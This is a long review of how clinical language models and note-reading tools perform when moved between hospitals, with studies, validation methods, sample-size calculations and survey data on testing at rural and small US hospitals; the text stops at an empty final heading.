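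Sunshine is a large public hospital in Melbourne's western suburbs, whose residents come from many cultures and speak many languages. The AUPRC was about 0.07 lower there than at the Royal Melbourne. Training the last stage on Sunshine's own notes raised it only from 0.816 to 0.824, so most of the shortfall seems to come from something that makes the task harder at Sunshine, rather than from training on another hospital's notes. However, the locally trained version had fewer examples of self-harm to learn from (644 before screening, compared with 1,082), so more local notes might have helped further.

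Self-harm was also rarer at Sunshine (1.06% of notes) than in the Royal Melbourne test set (1.37%). If the system had caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate, this difference would have lowered its precision from 0.84 to about 0.80. Precision fell to 0.71, so the rarity of self-harm explains only part of the drop. Many of the studies above did not train a local model for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether a model scored lower at another hospital because it had been moved or because the notes there were more difficult.

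### Why some models moved better than others

How well software works at a new hospital seems to depend most on the task. It worked well when the note stated the answer in words that most doctors share, as with the surgical approach in a hip replacement or the date of a seizure. The de-identification models of Posada and colleagues show the same contrast within one task, since they had trouble with hospital names but reliably found dates and record numbers in notes from other sources.

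Models that predict future events have had less consistent results at other hospitals. Those predicting death in intensive care worked fairly well, but ClinicLLM, which predicts readmission, failed at one hospital. One possible reason is that death in intensive care depends largely on how ill the patient is, which the first day's notes describe in detail, whereas much of what leads to readmission is missing from an admission note. But these studies differ in so many other ways that the outcome being predicted may not be the main reason.

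A shared record system is a weaker explanation for how well models transferred. UCSF and Mills-Peninsula both used Epic, and models transferred better between them than between Mills-Peninsula and Beth Israel. But models transferred best between UCSF and Beth Israel, whose records came from different systems. ClinicLLM failed at Hospital 4 even though its hospitals belonged to one health system.

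More training data and a more advanced model each made little difference when models were tested at a new hospital. *Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and BERT (Large Language Model) Approaches* (2024) describes models that predict from a triage note whether an emergency patient will be admitted. The team trained them on four hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system and tested them on a fifth. As the training set grew from 10,000 patients to about a million, the AUC of a BERT model rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and that of a much simpler model that weights individual words rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

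Small test sets are a bigger problem for interpreting the results. The tests at Yale's community hospitals, in Michigan for epilepsy and in Iowa for hip replacements used between 50 and 139 notes each. Tests this small can rule out a severe loss of performance, but they can easily miss a moderate one, and they have almost no power to detect problems with rare conditions.

The choice of hospitals also makes success more likely. Most teams tested their models at another academic centre or at a hospital in their own health system, where research staff could extract the notes and check the answers. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025), for example, developed models on ward patients at the University of Chicago and validated them externally at the University of Wisconsin.

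A model that works well when moved from one hospital to another may not work as well in the other direction. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (2025), a model trained at Beth Israel did about as well at Massachusetts General Hospital as models did in tests within a single hospital, but a model trained at Massachusetts General did significantly worse at Beth Israel. Both are large Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston, so even very similar hospitals can't be treated as interchangeable.

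The community and regional hospitals in these studies, such as Mills-Peninsula and Latrobe, are mostly fairly large. None of the studies lists a critical access hospital among its test sites, so there is no direct evidence of how these models would perform on notes from a hospital with three inpatients and no doctor on site at night.

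## Whether large general-purpose language models avoid the problem

Most of the models in the previous section were small, each trained for a single task. Many developers now instead give written instructions to a large general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Meta's Llama. There are two reasons to expect such a model to work better at a new hospital. It was trained on an enormous and varied collection of text, so it has probably processed many examples of "SOB", "dyspnoea" and "short of breath" and can treat them as one symptom. And if nobody trains it on a hospital's labelled notes, it cannot learn that hospital's shortcuts from them.

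Both reasons apply mainly to reading notes, and much less to predicting events such as readmission, which depend on more than the words in the note.

### Finding facts in unfamiliar notes

In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) compared the two approaches on the task of assigning each line of a note to a section, such as allergies or social history. They trained eight small models on MIMIC-III notes from Boston, then tested them on 100 obstetric admission notes from the University of Illinois Chicago. Four general-purpose models did the same task with only an instruction, a list of sections and a short example of the output. The table gives F1 scores, weighted so that common sections count for more.

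| Model | MIMIC-III notes | Chicago obstetric notes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained on MIMIC-III | 0.76–0.79 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The trained models did better in Boston, and three of the four general models did better in Chicago. However, the general models had an easier task in Chicago, where they chose from 28 sections instead of 51. The specialty changed along with the hospital, so the trained models' losses can't all be due to the change of hospital. The general models also invented section names, which the trained models could not do. Mistral did this on 18% of the Chicago lines, and the largest Llama model did it on 0.09%.

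General-purpose models have done well on clinical notes they were not trained on. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly about the records of 183 patients having breast cancer screening or treatment, although Finnish probably makes up little of its training text. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested 22 models on 2,416 reports of brain and neck vessel procedures from three hospitals. When experts reviewed the disputed cases, Llama 3.3 was more accurate than staff without clinical training on seven of eight items, and about as accurate as junior medical students.

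A model trained for the task can still do better than a general-purpose one where labelled reports are available. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026), five models without task-specific training had F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.89 for extracting facts about lung tumours, but a trained system did better on most items. The five models needed no labelled reports, which would matter more to a small hospital than a few points of accuracy.

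The self-harm system that did almost as well at Latrobe as in Melbourne also used a general-purpose language model to read the notes, so its performance at Latrobe is the most encouraging result from outside a big city.

Model size matters a great deal, though. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used open models to identify patients' other illnesses from notes at a hospital in Calgary, Canada. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, found 97% of the conditions, but only 40% of those it reported were correct. A hospital that can't send notes to a cloud service and has only a modest computer may be limited to models of about this size.

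Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, with 46 models, 29 conditions and 380 notes. Some notes came from MIMIC and the rest from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a federal research hospital in Maryland. Llama 3.3 had the best F1 score, 0.725, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.722 and GPT-4o 0.707. Scores depended heavily on the condition. Claude and GPT models scored about 0.93 for hypertension but about 0.77 for drug abuse. Llama models averaged 0.12 for drug abuse, pulled down by the smaller and older ones.

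Some of the errors may have been made by the people who labelled the notes. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston ones, and a senior radiologist checked only some of their work. The models' instructions also did not specify whether a past illness should count. The study is weak evidence about how performance varies between hospitals, because its main scores pool both hospitals and the two sets of notes also differ in type and labeller.

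Most of the general models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably read notes better.

### General models fine-tuned at one hospital

Fine-tuning a general model on one hospital's notes can bring back some dependence on that hospital. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026), Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-24B to find six conditions, including diabetes and hypertension, in the records of sleep clinic patients at the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. They then applied it unchanged to 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.88, mainly because the model missed more cases.

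A drop of 0.04 is small for a move from German to English and from a sleep clinic to a general hospital. The two scores also use different standards, because doctors labelled the Bern records by reading them, whereas the Boston labels came from billing codes. If a summary mentions high cholesterol but nobody billed for it, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong. If the code is there but the summary leaves the condition out, the model appears to have missed a case. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labels rather than from how well the model reads Boston's notes.

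The loss was larger for diagnosis coding in Taiwan. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BioMistral, a version of Mistral adapted to biomedical text, on discharge summaries from a university hospital in Kaohsiung. They tested it on newer summaries from the same hospital and, without retraining, on summaries from Taitung MacKay Memorial Hospital.

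| Measure | Kaohsiung, late 2024 | Taitung, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all codes | 0.779 | 0.636 |
| F1, 50 most common codes | 0.920 | 0.757 |
| Main diagnosis code correct | 0.728 | 0.573 |

The main diagnosis matters most to a hospital's finances because it helps determine the payment for the stay. The model got this diagnosis wrong in 43% of cases in Taitung, compared with 27% in Kaohsiung. Older kinds of model did much worse. The precision of one based on BERT fell from 0.875 to 0.137.

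Different coding habits could explain part of this gap. Eleven coders assigned the Kaohsiung codes and three others assigned the Taitung codes, in different years. Even careful coders who interpret a summary the same way can disagree about which secondary illnesses to code. The Kaohsiung score may also be too high, because coders there were already using a prototype of the system when they coded the test summaries and may sometimes have accepted its suggestions. Dai and colleagues did not train a model on Taitung's notes, so their study doesn't show how much of the gap local training could close.

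When the team removed near-duplicate summaries from the training data, the F1 score rose by 0.01 in Kaohsiung but by 0.06 in Taitung. This suggests that repeated local text was part of the problem. The duplicates seem to have taught the model phrases that were more useful in Kaohsiung than in Taitung.

### Housing, work and other social circumstances

Facts about a patient's life are a good test of the argument for general models, because people describe them in ordinary language rather than medical terms. These facts are also hard to find outside clinical notes. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* that coded data often leaves them out.

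*Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* reports that a model trained on notes from Nantes University Hospital found at least one social determinant of health for 95.8% of patients, while diagnosis codes recorded one for only 2.8%. Across four sets of notes, the model's F1 score was above 0.80 for marital status, tobacco, alcohol and other subjects that doctors routinely record. It was lower for housing, income and education, which had few training examples or very varied wording.

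Researchers disagree about how far a general model would solve this. In *Reply to Wang* (2025), part of an exchange of letters about models for this task, Gabriel accepts that a general model given instructions may work better than the models trained in the original study, but argues that privacy rules keep hospital records out of many general models' training text, so these models may not be adapted to the way clinicians write. Models pretrained on a single hospital's notes may instead be too closely adapted to one way of writing.

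GPT-4 successfully identified housing problems in Providence's notes without being trained on them, which is some evidence that general models can avoid the single-centre problem. But that result covers one health system, and separate scores for its urban and rural sites would be more useful here than the overall figure.

### Predicting what happens next

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, by a team at NYU Langone Health in New York, is the most thorough test of general models on prediction. The team built Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and compared it with much larger general models. They pretrained Lang1 from scratch on an equal mix of web text and NYU notes, drawn from 627 billion tokens of web text and 80 billion tokens of notes.

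The test had five multiple-choice tasks. Models used discharge notes to predict readmission within 30 days. They used admission notes to predict death in hospital, the length of the stay, whether the insurer would at first refuse to pay, and a score for the patient's other illnesses that the team calculated from diagnosis codes. The main results are for notes from 2024, later than any used in training.

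Without training on these tasks, even the best general models did poorly on four of the five. Models including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 had AUCs on those four ranging from 0.366, well below chance, to 0.717. They predicted death in hospital much better, with a best AUC of 0.942. This may be because an admission note usually describes how ill the patient is but contains little about, for example, an insurer's rules.

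Fine-tuning made a large difference. Afterwards, Lang1-1B, the version of Lang1 with 1 billion parameters, scored higher on every task than the best model without fine-tuning, by 0.017 for death in hospital and 0.237 for insurance refusals. It also beat a general model with 70 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned using a less compute-intensive method, which adjusts only a small part of the model.

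Lang1 did no better than the general models before fine-tuning. During pretraining it got steadily better at reading-comprehension questions, but its AUC on the hospital tasks, including predicting readmission, stayed near or below chance, even after it had trained on billions of words of NYU's own notes. Some of this failure could come from the multiple-choice format, which small models may struggle with before fine-tuning. Similarly, ClinicLLM failed at one New York hospital even though it predicted the wording of that hospital's notes well.

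For hospitals without their own labelled data, it matters more whether fine-tuning at NYU helps elsewhere. The team fine-tuned Lang1-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, a general model of the same size, on notes from either NYU or Boston, and tested every version on the Boston notes in MIMIC-III. The table gives the AUCs.

| Task | Lang1-1B, trained on NYU notes | Lang1-1B, trained on Boston notes | Llama-3.2-1B, trained on NYU notes | Llama-3.2-1B, trained on Boston notes |
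|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death in hospital | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

Lang1's scores barely changed with which hospital's notes the team used. The differences were roughly within the margin of error, which is about 0.014 for readmission and larger for the other tasks. Llama did better with notes from the other hospital than with notes from the one it was tested on, probably because NYU supplied 362,259 labelled notes for readmission and Boston only 42,180. When the team cut NYU's set to the same size, Llama's scores from the two sources were similar.

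Comparing a model's scores at two hospitals can overstate how much performance is lost by moving it. Lang1-1B had an AUC for readmission of about 0.765 at NYU and 0.664 in Boston. Training on Boston's own notes gave only 0.677, so most of the drop seems to come from Boston's patients or records being harder to predict from.

The predicted risks may have transferred less well than the ranking of patients, because the outcomes differed in frequency between the two hospitals. About 11% of NYU's patients were readmitted, compared with 6% in the Boston data. Only 1.9% of NYU's patients died in hospital, compared with 10.6% in the Boston data, where every patient had been in intensive care. A model that kept NYU's average risk would predict 19 deaths per 1,000 Boston patients, when 106 occurred. The real error would be smaller, because intensive care notes describe sicker people. The team checked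 calibration only at NYU.

Both are large academic centres, so the transfer is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a community hospital. Even within NYU's own area, readmission predictions were best for patients from Brooklyn and worst for those from Queens. They were also worse for people aged 85 to 90 than for any other age group, and many small hospitals have a high share of elderly patients.

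A newer general model did much better on a different set of predictions. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) cut the records of 702 MIMIC-III admissions at a random point. A language model used the earlier notes to write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and then, in a separate step, used the later notes to answer them. On 500 test questions, GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.795 with no training on the task, and its predicted risks were well calibrated. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.699 before fine-tuning and 0.799 after training on 6,400 such questions.

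About 137 of the 500 events happened, so the margin of error on each AUC is roughly ±0.05, and GPT-5 and the fine-tuned model were effectively level. This is good evidence that general models can predict clinical events without local training. But these events took place during the same stay, often within days, and intensive care doctors tend to write down what they are worried about. Readmission and insurance refusals depend more on things outside the note, and NYU did not test GPT-5 on them. Turtel and colleagues work for a company that makes the training software they used, and all their patients came from one hospital.

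### What better reading leaves unsolved

A model can sometimes infer a fact that a note only implies. Deng and colleagues give the example of a record that mentions a breathing machine for sleep but never names sleep apnoea. But no model can recover a fact that is absent from the record altogether, such as the result of a scan the hospital has no machine for, or whether anyone at home can help the patient take their medicines. A more capable model may even make such gaps harder to notice, if it answers just as fluently when the information is missing.

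A separate problem is that a condition can be more common in one hospital's notes than in another's. In the notes that Mukherjee and colleagues labelled, anaemia from blood loss affected 26.5% of the Boston patients and 0.6% of the NIH patients. If a model found 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other patients at both hospitals, 85% of its flags would be right in Boston, but less than 10% would be right at the NIH. Part of the gap in rates comes from comparing discharge summaries with admission notes, which clinicians write before much of the bleeding and treatment happens. A hospital could state its own rate in the model's instructions, but it would first have to count its cases.

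Instructions can also be fitted to one hospital's writing habits and then used at another. After seeing their model's mistakes, Deng and colleagues added lists of synonyms and abbreviations to the instructions, including the German for high blood pressure, along with examples of negated and past conditions. These additions were sensible, but they act like a small training set that reflects how people in Bern write. A developer who refines a prompt on notes from an academic medical centre also fits it to that centre, even though the model itself has not changed. This is easier to reverse than training. Palacios and colleagues removed most of their model's errors on local identifiers by describing those identifiers in the prompt.

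Instructions tuned to one version of a model might not suit the next. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the largest text-only Qwen 2.5 model found 58.4% of the conditions, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor of the same size. The newer model made fewer false claims, however, which some hospitals would prefer.

### Notes that a model may already have seen

General-purpose models may have been trained on MIMIC notes, which would make MIMIC a weaker test of them. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that this may be true of some of the models they tested. Researchers must agree not to share the notes, so the notes are less likely than an ordinary web page to be in a training set, but copies or excerpts could still have reached one. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders can't easily check.

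Exposure would matter most for prediction. If a model had seen a patient's discharge summary in training, it might recall how the stay ended instead of estimating the risk from the earlier notes. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5 or any other model discussed here. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their conclusions about model size and age held after they adjusted for which hospital a note came from, but this adjustment does not measure how much exposure raised the scores on Boston's notes. In the section-labelling test, Llama 3.3 did worse on MIMIC than on the Chicago notes, which is weak evidence against a benefit from exposure, but MIMIC's longer list of sections could also explain the difference.

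Private notes avoid most of the risk that a model has been trained on the notes used to test it, and NYU's notes from 2024 are a good example. The Chicago notes were a fair test when Karacan and colleagues used them, but the team has since put them on GitHub, so later models may be trained on them. Notes from small hospitals would be especially useful for testing because so few have been released.

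## Testing a model on a new hospital's notes, and who is able to do it

A hospital can test a model on its own notes before anyone relies on it. Statisticians worked out the method long ago, but testing requires labelled notes, staff time and access to the record system, and small hospitals are often short of all three.

### From a defined use to a silent trial

The hospital should first decide who will act on the model's output, when, and how, because the right test depends on the use. A model that lists patients for a nurse to phone must put the right patients at the top, whereas one that counts falls for an annual report can miss some and wrongly count others as long as the total is about right. Before seeing any results, the hospital should write down the outcome, the type of note, the cut-off for an alert and the lowest score it would accept.

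It should also choose whether to score the model on each mention of a condition, each note or each patient, a distinction made by Tamang and colleagues. If three notes record the same fall and the model finds it in one, its recall is 33% by note and 100% by patient. If the aim is to alert staff to stop a sedative, one detection is enough, provided it comes early.

Next, the hospital takes every note of the chosen type from a continuous period, or a random sample of them, because hand-picked notes tend to be tidier than typical ones. A full year is best, because it covers winter illnesses and staff changes. The test should use each note as it stood when the model would have read it, since an attending may correct a resident's note a day later.

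Simple counts can reveal problems before anyone starts labelling. Tamang and colleagues examined about 50 million notes from more than 260 US rheumatology practices and found dates as early as 1800 and as late as 8018. The notes averaged only 30 words, so many of them contained little text for a model to use.

Clinicians then label the notes without seeing the model's output. People who have seen a plausible answer tend to accept it, which may have raised the scores in the Michigan epilepsy test and the Kaohsiung coding test. At least two people should label some of the same notes independently, because experts often disagree. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52, so no model could have matched all of them on the other 48. Written rules help with cases like "afebrile", where people disagree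 about what should count.

With the labels, the hospital can measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, whether its predicted risks match the actual rates, and how many cases it misses at the chosen cut-off. It should repeat these measurements for groups the model might work less well for, such as older people, those who need an interpreter and those transferred from elsewhere. ClinicLLM, the New York readmission model, was much worse at ranking patients over 60 than at ranking young adults.

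A stricter check for shortcuts is to compare similar patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely above chance. To test a model that reads notes, a hospital could match patients on ward, note author and template.

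The last step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live notes but the staff treating patients don't see its output. The hospital stores each prediction and later compares it with what happened. This can reveal problems that a test on old notes may miss, such as notes that reach the model too late or lose their formatting on the way. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of models for surgical patients, warns that good results on past records should not automatically justify use at the bedside.

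A silent trial is also the last chance to test the model on outcomes it has not influenced. Once nurses phone the patients at highest risk, some will stay well because of the call, and the model's correct warnings about them will look like false alarms.

### How many notes a test needs

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, usually determines the size of the test, because only true cases count towards it. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, the number of true cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is approximately

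n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the hospital expects a sensitivity of 0.85 and wants to know it to within 0.05, it needs 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 196 true cases.

Those cases may be rare. At Latrobe, the regional hospital in Australia, 1.7% of triage notes described self-harm. A random sample would need about 11,500 notes (196 / 0.017) to include 196 cases. At a minute per note, labelling them would take one person about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work.

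The table shows how much a hospital saves by accepting a wider margin. The last column uses the median critical access hospital, which has 5,467 emergency visits a year, and assumes one triage note per visit.

| Margin of error | True cases needed | Notes to label if 10% are positive | Notes to label if 1.7% are positive | Years of triage notes at 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 196 | 1,960 | 11,500 | 2.1 |
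| ±0.07 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,900 | 1.1 |
| ±0.10 | 49 | 490 | 2,900 | 0.5 |

To compare two groups of patients with the same precision, the hospital needs the full number of cases in each group. Studying false alarms takes much less labelling. If about 85% of the model's alerts are right, labelling 196 alerts gives a margin of error of ±5 percentage points on that figure, however rare the condition is.

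### What a small hospital can do instead

A small hospital can avoid reading most of its notes by screening them first, as the newer self-harm system in Victoria does. If a similar screen kept 96% of the real cases and 6% of a year's triage notes at the median critical access hospital, staff would have about 330 notes to label, a day's work. If self-harm were as common as at Latrobe, these would include about 89 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 0.07.

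This approach leaves the notes the screen discards unlabelled, so the test will overstate the model's sensitivity if the screen and the model miss the same unusual wording. Checking a sample of the discarded notes only partly solves this. Even if staff read 300 of them and find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 50 missed cases among the 5,100 discarded. The hospital therefore has to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere that the screen works.

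A very small test can still expose a serious failure. If a model finds only 15 of 30 true cases, its sensitivity is probably between 0.33 and 0.67, so a developer's claim of 0.85 is not credible for that hospital. But finding 26 of the 30 would not rule out a moderate drop in sensitivity.

Some checks need no labelling. Suppose a hospital has 350 stays a year and a model predicts 52 readmissions. If the model's risks are right, the actual number should fall between about 39 and 65. A count of 30 would mean that the predicted risks are too high, provided the hospital has checked that it isn't missing patients who were readmitted elsewhere. *Validation of prediction models*, a study of deaths among patients with heart failure, suggests that overall risk is the right thing to check, because the overall risk of death varied substantially between hospitals while the effect of each predictor hardly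 varied. That study did not use notes, whose wording may vary more than the coded predictors did.

Small hospitals can also pool their notes for a test, or each run the same test using shared labelling rules. Ten hospitals with 20 cases each would together have enough cases for a precise overall figure. They should still look at each hospital's results, since a good average could hide one hospital where the model fails.

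### Leaving out one hospital at a time

A developer with notes from several hospitals can estimate how well a model will work at a new one before selling it. With five hospitals, the developer trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test site once. Statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation. The developer can then train the final model on the notes from all five.

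Hospitals in the same health system often share templates and staff, so leaving out a whole system can be more informative. The method also gives little information about types of hospital that are missing from the data. For example, leaving out each of five academic medical centres in turn shows how a model might do at a sixth such centre, but not at a hospital with 25 beds.

Developers should report the result for each hospital, because an average mostly reflects the largest ones. ClinicLLM's average AUC is 0.735 when each hospital is weighted by its number of training notes, yet the model was close to useless at Hospital 4.

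They should also report how much performance varies between hospitals. Suppose a model's average AUC across 24 hospitals is 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between hospitals. Ignoring the sampling error within each hospital, the average is accurate to about ±0.02. A buyer needs the likely range for the next hospital, which is wider, at about ±0.11, or 0.66 to 0.88. Testing at more hospitals makes the average more precise but does little to narrow the range for the next hospital, because the hospitals themselves differ.

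*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guide, gives the example of a well-known coronary heart disease model that overestimates risk by very different amounts in different settings. Reporting how often the outcome occurred next to the model's score at each hospital would help readers judge whether this could happen at their own.

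### The dispute over external and local validation

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give tests at other hospitals. *From bedside to bench* (June 2026) calls external validation essential for any tool that people will use outside the place where it was developed. Such testing shows whether the links between a model's inputs and the outcome hold for other patients, staff and health systems. One broad study can also inform hundreds of hospitals, including those that could never run their own.

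External validation studies are rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Seventeen tested a model in another region or institution, and four more used an independent outside dataset. The reviewers could not identify any separate test data in 136 of the studies. External validation is harder for models that read notes, because another hospital has to share its notes or run the model itself.

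Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. They point out that developers often choose outside datasets because they are available, rather than because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. For clinical notes, the available dataset is usually MIMIC.

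Youssef and colleagues also question whether we should expect a single fixed model to work everywhere, especially if its inputs reflect how a hospital operates. They would want to know how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much the patients and care differ. Staff may also respond differently to the same alert, so a model that helps patients at one hospital may not help them at another.

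There are strong reasons to repeat the tests. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for predicting kidney injury that researchers built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and followed until 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Notes can change faster than that, for example when a hospital adopts a new template or an AI scribe. Vendors also replace the general-purpose models behind their products, sometimes within months.

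The work falls to the hospitals. If each of the 4,195 short-term general hospitals in the United States spent 190 hours labelling notes for one model, that would take about 800,000 hours in total, or roughly 400 people working full-time for a year. Many could manage with a less precise test, and Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can be valuable. But hospitals use many models, and would have to repeat the work for each. Youssef and the other five researchers work at Stanford, Oxford and Duke, which have far more staff for this than most hospitals.

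Both sides can cite the sepsis model sold by Epic as evidence. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an external test uncovered a problem: the model's AUC was only 0.63, far below the advertised figure. According to Youssef and colleagues, Epic responded with a local solution, announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

The two camps agree more than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Van Calster and colleagues, who want more external validation, also recommend a local study before a hospital uses a model. They oppose some journals' rule that every new model must come with an external validation, because researchers may pick the one setting where the model did well. Youssef and colleagues accept that models need to be reliable across hospitals, but doubt that external validation can establish this. The two camps disagree mainly about what a developer should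 have to prove before a hospital starts its own tests.

In two other papers, the test a model needs depends on where people will use it. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends testing on new data from a representative sample of the model's target population. The review of models for surgical patients says that local tests may be enough for a model that one institution builds for itself, but that tests elsewhere become important once others want to use it.

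Local validation is a poor replacement for external validation at small hospitals. The hospitals that differ most from the one that supplied the training notes are the least able to run a local test, even though they need it most. They would benefit most from external studies that include hospitals like theirs, followed by a modest local check. A large academic centre with its own data scientists can reasonably rely more on its own results.

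### Which hospitals test their models

National surveys of US hospitals cover predictive AI of all kinds, and most of these models probably don't read notes. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Everson and colleagues analysed the 2024 survey and found that 65.6% of hospitals using predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. After introducing the models, 53.3% monitored them. About a third did none of these for most of their models.

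The next table breaks down the 2024 results by type of hospital. It shows the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their record system that tested or monitored most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
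| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

Belonging to a health system seems to matter more than size or location. Rates of accuracy testing differ by 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, by 15 between urban and rural hospitals, and by 9 between the largest and smallest hospitals. These comparisons overlap, since many independent hospitals are also small and rural.

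The figures for system members may overstate how many hospitals tested models on their own data, because the survey asked about tests on data from the "hospital or health system". A rural hospital could answer yes even if its parent organisation had tested the model only at a large city hospital. That test would miss a failure like ClinicLLM's at Hospital 4. Hospitals also reported their own practices, and only about half of those invited took part.

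Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, is a rural hospital that relies on its parent system. In Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026), its chief medical officer says that Mercy's data scientists and clinicians vet AI before, during and after its introduction, and that an independent rural hospital might not have such resources. The article does not report whether Mercy tests each tool on Ada's patients.

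Cost and a lack of technical staff are obvious reasons for not testing. The 2023 study also suggests that some hospitals may underestimate the harm a model can do, have no financial reason to test it, or believe that nobody requires them to, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins or had built their own models.

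Careful testing does not always come before adoption. Everson and colleagues found that 40% of hospitals with all three kinds of check were already using generative AI, compared with 61% of those with only one. Hospitals with all three were more likely to be planning to introduce it within a year. Caution may explain their slower adoption, but the survey can't establish that.

Published research does little to fill the gap for rural hospitals. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found only 26 studies from 2010 to April 2025. Fourteen were about predictive models and the rest about data or research infrastructure. Only one of the 14 tested a model somewhere other than where it was developed. Two used clinical text, one to identify reasons for appointments and the other to predict COVID-19 test results. None of the 26 trained,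 tested or used generative AI in a rural setting, and half named a lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation.

### The rural health programme

Congress created the five-year, $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program in 2025, partly to offset the effect of Medicaid cuts on rural areas. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that states are using some of the money to expand AI in rural healthcare, despite little evidence that it improves patients' health or access to care there.

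Several plans involve tools that could read notes. States told the programme they wanted AI for charting, coding and referrals, and some want it to search patients' charts for health risks. Everson, who led the 2024 survey analysis and is now at Georgetown University, told KFF Health News that rural organisations run a high risk of signing contracts they will regret. Some states are using their grants to set up groups that will help rural facilities choose, vet or monitor AI tools. Such a group could run one test for many small hospitals, spreading the cost of labelling.

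The programme requires little evidence. A spokesperson for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, said the agency had no reporting requirements specific to AI but was preparing a form for overall progress and outcomes. Many states' applications mention tracking only how widely facilities adopt AI. Vermont, for example, requires organisations that receive money for AI scribes to report how many clinicians and patients the software serves, but not how much time it saves. Connecticut will track how often AI monitoring devices give accurate alerts, which is more useful but would not reveal the patients whom the devices miss.

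States must send progress reports to the federal government but don't have to publish them, so outsiders may not see the results either (Zionts, 2026, *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*). Brian Whitacre, an economist who studies rural hospitals' use of AI, told Oklahoma State University that the programme promotes AI without guidelines on what to use it for or how to evaluate it.

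The money has also become less predictable. In early November 2026, *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America's Health* (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026) reported that states did not know how much they would get in the second year, because federal officials needed more time to decide. Later that month, 18 Democrats in Congress wrote to the head of CMS about the delay and what they called an "alarming lack of public transparency" (Tribble, 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*). A state unsure of its next grant may hesitate to hire people for several years of software testing.

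### What the rules ask for

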